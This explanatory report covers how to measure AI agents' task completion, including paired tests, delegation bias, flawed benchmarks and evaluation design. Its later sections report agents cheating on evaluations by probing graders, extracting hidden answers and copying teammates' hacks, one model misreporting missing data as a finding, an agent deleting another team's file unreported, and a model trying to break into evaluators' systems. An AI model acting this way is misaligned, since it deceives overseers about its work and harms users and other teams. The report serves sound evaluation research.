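Partial credit addresses the loss of information by giving each run a score between 0 and 1. In one programming task from *Beyond pass@1*, an agent gets 0.25 for finding the cause of a slow database query, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. Partial credit helps most when agents rarely finish. Distinguishing a 5% completion rate from a 10% one takes about 430 runs per agent. If the same agents had average partial scores of 0.4 and 0.5, with a standard deviation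 of 0.25, about 100 runs per agent would be enough.

The saving is worthwhile only if partial scores rank agents in the same order as completed tasks. An agent that always does four of five equal parts scores 0.8 but never finishes, while one that finishes half its runs and achieves nothing in the others averages 0.5. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports the share of runs that clear a pass-or-fail hurdle separately from the scores of the runs that clear it.

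Paired comparisons are cheaper because they need no new tasks or scoring rules. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and the evaluator compares their results task by task. Suppose agent A completes 160 of 200 tasks and agent B completes 180. Both complete 155, A alone completes 5, B alone completes 25, and neither completes the other 15. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the 30 tasks on which the agents differ:

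(|25 − 5| − 1)² ÷ (25 + 5) = 12.0

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With this much agreement between the agents, an evaluator would need about 110 tasks to detect a difference between completion rates of 80% and 90%, instead of 200 separate runs per agent. The reduction depends on the same tasks being difficult for both agents, and it applies only to comparing them, because the margin of error on each agent's own completion rate stays the same.

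Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between tasks cancels out. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each question is run ten times instead of once. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6 points.

Evaluators can also save money by stopping a test early. A zero-failure test can end at the first failure, and an agent with a 95% success rate would fail after about 20 runs on average, long before the 299th. When comparing two agents, however, stopping as soon as the difference looks significant makes a false finding more likely. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the evaluator must choose the stopping points in advance and require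 stronger evidence at each one.

Stopping individual runs early saves money on agents that are stuck, but it counts as a failure any stopped run that would have recovered. *Beyond pass@1*, for example, ended a run if the agent made the same tool call with the same inputs at least three times in six steps.

The order of the tasks matters if a test might stop unexpectedly. In a trial for the same study, three models hit a daily limit on free use after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Running the tasks in random order would have spread the missing runs across all lengths.

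## How often do agents finish real work unaided?

When OpenAI's staff give its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company estimates that the agents finish 46% of them without human intervention. At Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, no model yet does the group's own work to the standard it expects of an employee. The two results look so different partly because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, while Epoch picked tasks that its staff do regularly.

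### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports the 46% rate for October 2026, which is about the closest available measure of intervention-free completion in everyday work. The rate in March was 23%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are much lower than METR's working-week horizon might suggest, perhaps because a job that takes a researcher three hours on a familiar project would take a newcomer far longer.

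An AI classifier judges whether the agents succeeded. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures from the two reports don't form a single trend.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose a classifier can determine the outcomes of 100 tasks but not of another 50, and agents finished 46 of the 100 unaided. The success rate for all 150 is then between 31%, if every undetermined task failed, and 64%, if every one succeeded.

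According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The ordinary success rate on those tasks was therefore more than twice the unaided rate. It would probably overestimate how often agents would succeed unattended, though some of the interventions may have been unnecessary.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. That 54-point gap is more than twice the improvement from March to October on two-to-four-hour tasks. The 46% figure is therefore a poor basis for planning in a team that mainly writes serving code.

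### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It estimates that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A task can count even if somebody corrected Claude along the way or did the last part.

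In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude finds the fault in a broken pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude clearly led this task, but it finished unaided only if the engineer's approval doesn't count as an intervention, and published definitions differ on that.

The two companies also divide by different totals. OpenAI's rate covers only the tasks that researchers delegated, while Anthropic's index covers all of its research and development work. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so one 40-hour task counts as much as 40 one-hour tasks.

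Imagine a lab with 1,000 tasks of equal length. Its staff do 600 themselves and give 400 to agents. The agents finish 184 unaided, do most of another 76 under supervision and fail at 140.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks finished unaided | 184 ÷ 400 | 46% |
| All work led by agents | (184 + 76) ÷ 1,000 | 26% |
| All work finished unaided by agents | 184 ÷ 1,000 | 18.4% |

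OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% could both be true of this one lab, so we can't use them to rank the two companies' agents. If the staff delegated another 400 tasks of the same kind to agents, the share of work led by agents would double to 52%, but the unaided rate on delegated tasks would stay at 46%. Some of the growth in Anthropic's figure may come from people delegating more.

Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact figure. Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the way Claude rates tasks also changed.

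### Ordinary tasks at Epoch AI

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They judged the results by the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to an AI.

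Hong and colleagues describe 65% as "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, none of which met the standard Epoch would apply to an employee.

Average scores like these can rise a long way before agents finish many tasks. If a result must meet ten requirements, and success on each is independent, an agent that meets each one 65% of the time produces an acceptable result about 1% of the time. At 95%, the figure is about 60%. Hong and colleagues also point out that the requirements agents already meet may be the easy ones.

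Some of the failures would have had serious consequences if nobody had noticed them. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who knew how the experiment worked had to read the result closely to catch this, and then decide how much of the rest to trust.

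Epoch's choice of tasks also keeps the completion rate low. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator starts with ten tasks and removes four once agents can do them, the completion rate on the remaining six may be zero even though agents can do 40% of the original set. Such a set is useful for finding out what agents still can't do, but to measure progress, the evaluator should keep the retired tasks in the total.

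### People choose what to delegate

A success rate on delegated tasks depends on which tasks people delegate, and they tend to delegate those they expect to succeed. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents between March and October. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore come from better agents, better choices of tasks by researchers, or both.

OpenAI's own figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks in both March and October. If its users ask only for serving code in March, its overall success rate is 25%. If 39% of their requests in October are for monitoring and the rest are for serving code, the rate rises to 46%, even though the agent has not improved. The real change in requests was probably less extreme, but it may have been in this direction, since OpenAI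 reported in September that monitoring was among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January.

The rate can also fall while the agent gets better, if people respond by giving it harder tasks. In this invented example, users delegate 100 tasks in each month:

| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42% |
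| October | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38% |

The agent has improved by 20 points on both kinds of task, but its overall rate has dropped by four. With the March mix of tasks, the October agent would have completed 62%.

People seem to be delegating longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. A single success rate for all Codex tasks would therefore understate the agent's improvement.

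OpenAI deals with part of this problem by comparing tasks of similar length. But tasks that take three hours can still differ greatly in difficulty, and a researcher who has worked with agents for six months will be better at picking tasks that agents can do.

Cheap agents also lead people to request work that nobody would otherwise have done. In a July note, Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR, including a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa calls such code "barely useful". If an agent finishes many small jobs of this kind, its completion rate rises, but its users gain little.

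A company could avoid most of these problems by setting aside a sample of the tasks its staff delegated in March and giving the same tasks to the October agent. This is harder if the code and data have changed since. Alternatively, the company could give agents a random sample of all incoming work, including tasks that nobody would have trusted them with. Staff would lose time on the failures, but the company would learn what share of all its work the agents can do.

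### Freelance projects and the range of jobs

Freelance projects are less affected by delegation bias, because a client originally wanted a person to do them. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a benchmark of such projects, and SWE-Lancer is another for programming. But people can only hire a freelancer for work they can explain to a stranger, which excludes much of what employees do. Freelancers also get feedback from clients, and feedback helped agents on UpBench too.

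*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, with the work people do in the United States. (This is not the Wang team that studied failed runs.) The researchers used an AI model to match a large sample of the tasks to a government database of occupations and work activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches, with about 90% agreement.

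Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, mainly programming, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields get very little attention even though most of their work is digital:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They largely omit skills for dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since benchmark builders prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers.

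The mix of tasks could have a large effect on a headline completion rate. Suppose an agent completes 80% of programming tasks and 20% of everything else. On a benchmark where four-fifths of the tasks are programming, it scores 68%. If programming is instead weighted at 7.6%, the field's share of employment, the same agent scores about 25%.

A benchmark with more tasks isn't necessarily more representative. SWE-Lancer's 198 tasks cover 8.7% of the fields of work in the study, while nine projects from the Remote Labor Index cover 21.7%. But nine projects are too few to measure a completion rate precisely. An agent that failed all nine could have a true success rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

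In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of the economy. They expect AI's impact to be very uneven, and note that many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify paying for a top model. Their benchmark, GDPx, therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate, and has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they think frontier AI matters most, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in their November results, despite doing badly at software engineering.

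Kan and colleagues chose fields that suit their goal of tracking the best models' progress. Predicting how many jobs agents could take over would require the broader coverage that Wang and colleagues recommend. In either case, an employer can't assume that the average applies to its own work, because even the top model overall was weak in one of the fields where agents get the most practice.

### People and agents together

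An agent that rarely finishes work unaided may still save people a lot of time. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. Agent A completes the job in half its attempts, but its failures are useless, so the person has to start again. Agent B never completes the job, but its attempts always need only an hour of repairs.

human time with A = 0.5 + (0.5 × 4) = 2.5 hours

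human time with B = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours

B saves more time even though its intervention-free completion rate is zero. If the job has to run overnight with nobody available, only A is useful.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) measured people and AI working together. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

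Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't make either model look better by choosing work that suited it. METR also didn't have to decide what counted as an intervention, since people were supposed to help. But this was a pilot with a single task, so the speed-up on other work could be very different. The 1.8 figure compares two AI models, so it can't be used to calculate how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI.

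That comparison has become difficult to make. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR started a new experiment that August, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The refusals probably made the estimated speed-up too low, since the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. METR also had trouble measuring the time spent on each task when developers ran several agents at once.

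Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In the 2025 study, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Time saved can also differ from value gained, so METR (2026) asked about them separately in a survey published in May. It defined value as what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable.

Kwa tried to estimate the difference at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

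increase in total output = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The increase is much smaller than eightfold because the other half of the work is no faster. Kwa's central estimate is even lower, about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up important code less than unimportant code. It could be below 2 if much of the new code is wordy or barely useful. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

### Questions for employers and safety evaluators

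An employer who wants to run jobs unattended should measure unaided completion on a random sample of those jobs and have the people who will use the results decide which are acceptable. OpenAI's 46% can't replace this test, because it depends on another company's tasks and on what its researchers chose to delegate. If staff will work alongside the agent, the employer should instead compare how much human time each accepted result takes with different agents, or without an agent if staff agree to work that way. Random assignment, as in METR's pilot, prevents one agent from getting the better workers or the easier jobs.

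Safety evaluators also need both kinds of measure. To find out whether an agent could carry out a harmful project with no human help, they should test unaided completion on the steps such a project would require. A low rate wouldn't rule out misuse, because a person could supply the help the agent needs. To assess that risk, evaluators would have to compare what people can do with and without the agent.

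A third concern is that AI could greatly accelerate its own development. The share of tasks that agents finish alone is only indirect evidence about this, because researchers may be limited by computing power or by the tasks agents can't do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the pace of progress more directly, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

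Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

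## What can a completed task hide?

In an intervention-free completion rate, "correct" usually means the result passed a check, which may cover only part of what the user wanted. An agent can pass with work that nobody would accept, by cheating, or after doing damage. The rate can also penalize an agent for rightly stopping to ask a question, and it counts a harmless failure the same as a disastrous one.

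### Passing the tests and being accepted

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared two ways of scoring the same work. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The automatic score used tests the agent never saw, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed these tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

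METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged whether the project could merge each one into its code without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting rules.

Four submissions is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were fit to merge, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four were. The faults were also fairly quick to repair. METR estimated that fixing a submission that had passed the tests would take a person 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours on average for the maintainers' original work.

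In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged, and it didn't tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model's adjusted score was 50%.

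Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had only stylistic faults, while others broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now over a year old.

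The 68% also shows how noisy reviewers' decisions are, since all of those changes had once been merged. METR's adjustment assumes that reviewers are equally overstrict with human and AI changes. If the maintainers recognised some of the old human changes, they may have been more lenient with them, which would make the AI changes look worse by comparison.

Reviewing every run would be expensive, so evaluators can review a sample. Suppose an agent passes the tests in 600 of 1,000 independent runs. A maintainer reviews 100 of those 600, chosen at random, and accepts 50. The estimated rate of acceptable work is then 30%, with a margin of error of about six points. Evaluators should also review a few failed runs, in case the tests rejected good work. METR did this for 27 issues and found one where the tests had done so.

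A weak check is therefore a fault in the definition of success, and evaluators can fix it by counting only work that its users would accept. Some benchmarks now do this. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, describes a benchmark that scores whether maintainers would merge a change. It reports that the best model in June scored 13.4% on the hardest subset.

### Tests that are themselves wrong

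Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that tests required details the instructions never mentioned. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the instructions left out.

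About 82 problems in the audit were flawed, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% at the time, so flawed problems could have caused most of their failures.

Models had also learned some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

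OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, but others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Incomplete tests, lucky guesses and memorized solutions could all have contributed to those passes.

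The effect of a faulty check on a completion rate is

reported rate = true rate × share of correct results that pass + (1 − true rate) × share of wrong results that pass

Suppose a check passes 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. An agent with a true completion rate of 50% gets a reported rate of 45% + 10% = 55%, and an agent with a true rate of 30% gets 27% + 14% = 41%. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14, and detecting it takes about twice as many runs. If only one of the agents has seen the solutions in training, even the order may be wrong.

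### When the agent cheats

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked on its cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the answer.

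Evaluators who catch an agent cheating still have to decide how to score the run. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 runs honestly, completes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its completion rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% (50 ÷ 80) if the evaluator discards the 20 runs. As with runs that a supervisor interrupts, nobody knows how those 20 would have ended if the agent had worked honestly, so its rate could have been anywhere from 50% to 70%.

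The choice matters even more for time horizons. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
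| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

A completion rate should count cheating as failure, because the user hasn't received the work. But this only works if the evaluator detects the cheating. Suppose the evaluator in the example catches 16 of the 20 cheating runs. The agent then scores 54%, ahead of an honest agent that scores 52%, even though it completes fewer tasks without cheating.

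Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't reliable. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs and has people review transcripts. NIST reviewed old agent evaluations in a similar way and warned that its tool might still have missed some cases.

A more automatic method is to plant loopholes whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such loopholes to an existing set of programming and command-line tasks. This removes the need for a human or AI judge, but an agent that finds a different loophole could still go unnoticed.

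Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon come from the tracker, and the others come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
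|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain. But the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

An evaluator can't subtract these rates from completion rates on another benchmark, because cheating depends on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Testing an agent alone may therefore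 underestimate how often it would cheat in a team with shared files or messages.

Counting cheating as failure corrects the completion rate only for the cheating that evaluators detect. They will miss some, so they should also publish the share of runs in which they detected cheating. If they caught one agent cheating in half its runs and another in 1%, readers have much more reason to doubt the first agent's remaining successes.

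### Damage along the way

An agent can do what the user asked and still cause harm. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check of free space alone would have passed the agent.

Wang and colleagues define a task in a way that can catch this. As well as the required outcome, the definition lists the actions the agent is authorised to take and the conditions that must hold throughout, such as "no other team loses a file". Completion requires only the outcome. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action was authorised and that none of the conditions was broken. The corresponding rate is

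compliant completion rate = runs that end in a correct result with no intervention and no violation ÷ all runs

Evaluators need the full log because the final state may show nothing wrong. An agent could copy a confidential file to an outside website and then delete its own copy. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restarted from a saved state can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments. The accounts might then show the right invoice as paid even though the company paid it twice.

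Someone also has to write the rules. A list of forbidden actions misses any harm that its writers didn't foresee. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything else counts as a violation, but an agent can then fail for using a sensible and harmless workaround.

In this invented example, an agent does 100 runs without help:

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70 | 10 |
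| Task not completed | 15 | 5 |

The ordinary completion rate is 80% and the compliant completion rate is 70%. The difference is the ten runs that reached the right result in the wrong way, which the stricter definition counts as failures. Neither definition separates the five runs that broke a rule and also failed the task from the 15 that failed without doing harm, because both count all 20 as failures.

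Some of the worst behaviour occurs in failed runs. AISI once set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It failed, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. The model's completion rate on that task would also have been zero if it had simply given up. The agent that renamed its own account in Wang and colleagues' example failed its task too, so its completion rate would not have revealed the unauthorised change, however completion was defined.

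Evaluators therefore need a separate violation rate that covers every run, finished or not. In the example above, this rate is 15%. It can't replace the completion rate, because an agent that does nothing commits no violations. The problem also extends beyond accidents of test design. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reports that agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

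### Questions, approvals and rescues

The strict definition treats three very different situations as failures:

- A needed clarification supplies information that the agent couldn't have found by itself, such as which of two customers called Smith should get a refund.
- A required approval is a decision that the organisation reserves for a person, for instance on any refund above $1,000.
- A rescue corrects a mistake or gets the agent moving again when it is stuck.

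Among human interventions, only a rescue is a sign that the agent did its job badly. An agent may also be right not to finish a task, for example if it discovers that a refund request is fraudulent. Wang and colleagues call this safe termination, and allow an agent to decline a task or hand it to a person under conditions specified in advance.

Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests. It completes 55 correctly on its own, 15 after a needed clarification, 10 after a required approval and 8 after a rescue. It rightly stops and reports a problem in 4 cases, and it gets the other 8 wrong.

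| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct results with no human involvement | 55% |
| The above, plus results after a required approval | 65% |
| The above, plus results after a needed clarification | 80% |
| The above, plus justified stops | 84% |
| The above, plus results after a rescue | 92% |

The strict rule lowers this agent's score by 29 points for behaviour expected of a good employee. It also rewards guessing. If the agent picked one of the two Smiths at random, it would be right about half the time, which would raise its score, but the other refunds would go to the wrong person.

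To credit needed questions, an evaluator has to decide in advance what information each task lacks. *π-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, does this with 100 tasks in which the user's opening request leaves out some requirements. An AI model plays the user and keeps track of each missing requirement. The agent may meet it unprompted, perhaps by remembering a preference from an earlier session, or ask a focused question about it. If the agent does neither, the simulated user has to volunteer the information. The benchmark's proactivity score is

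proactivity = (requirements met unprompted + requirements the agent asked about) ÷ all missing requirements

A separate completeness score measures how much of the finished work is correct. The simulated user eventually supplies everything the agent missed, so a passive agent can still get a high completeness score. The leading models also rank differently on proactivity and completeness. GPT-5.4 scored 67.0% on proactivity and 65.6% on completeness, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.5% and 67.6%, but both differences are about as large as the typical variation between runs.

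The proactivity formula gives equal credit for asking and for working out the answer, so an agent that asked about every missing requirement would score 100%. It also doesn't penalise questions whose answers were already in the user's files. An evaluator could discourage needless questions by preparing two versions of each task, one with a detail missing and one with it available, and checking that the agent asks only in the first.

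Evaluators need to prepare for justified stops in the same way. If they include some impossible tasks and count an honest report of the problem as success, an agent has a legitimate way to pass a test like the one AISI misconfigured. They should mix the impossible tasks with possible ones, so that an agent can't do well by giving up on everything.

Evaluators can therefore fix most of this problem by counting needed clarifications, required approvals and justified stops as successes, while still counting rescues as failures. But the resulting 84% would mislead a company that wants the refunds processed overnight. With nobody there to answer or approve, 25 of those requests would still be waiting in the morning, so the company needs to know both numbers.

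### Failures that cost more

Two agents with the same completion rate can cause very different losses. The expected cost of an agent's failures is

expected cost per run = chance of each kind of failure × its cost, added up over all kinds

Suppose agents A and B each complete 900 of 1,000 runs. Each time A fails, it reports that it couldn't finish, and somebody redoes the job for $20. B fails in the same way 95 times, but in the other five failures it deletes customer records, which costs $10,000 each time.

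cost for A = 100 × $20 ÷ 1,000 = $2 per run

cost for B = (95 × $20 + 5 × $10,000) ÷ 1,000 = $51.90 per run

If each completed run is worth $30, A earns the company $25 per run after the cost of its failures, while B loses the company nearly $25 per run. Raising B's completion rate wouldn't necessarily make it profitable. If B's developer eliminated 90 of the 95 harmless failures, B would complete 99% of its runs, but its remaining failures would still cost an average of $50.10 per run.

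How much harm a failure does often depends on whether anyone notices it. A run that ends in an error message wastes some time, but a wrong result that looks finished may go into a payroll or a research paper and do more harm the longer it stays there. This is another reason to treat an agent that stops and reports a problem differently from one that confidently submits bad work.

Data on real losses are poor. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An AI model rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The rest have no rating. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a misnamed file. The collection also can't show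 how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

It does suggest how uneven the costs might be. If a negligible incident cost nothing, a minor one $10, a significant one $500 and a severe one $50,000, the severe incidents would account for about 95% of the total loss, despite being only 3.4% of the reports. With costs like these, an employer would learn more from the rate of severe failures than from the overall failure rate.

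A pass-or-fail score can't show the size of a loss, however success is defined. Evaluators need to report expected loss separately, or at least the number of failures at each level of severity. Employers would have to supply their own estimates of loss, because deleting a hospital's records does far more harm than deleting a test database, even though the action is the same.

But the rate of rare failures is hard to measure. An evaluator who gave agent B only 100 runs would have a 61% chance of seeing none of its expensive failures, and might conclude that it was as safe as A. Even 1,000 runs without such a failure would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At $10,000 per failure, that rate could still cost the company an average of $30 per run, as much as a completed run is worth. The company may find it cheaper to limit the damage by keeping backups or not allowing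 the agent to delete records.
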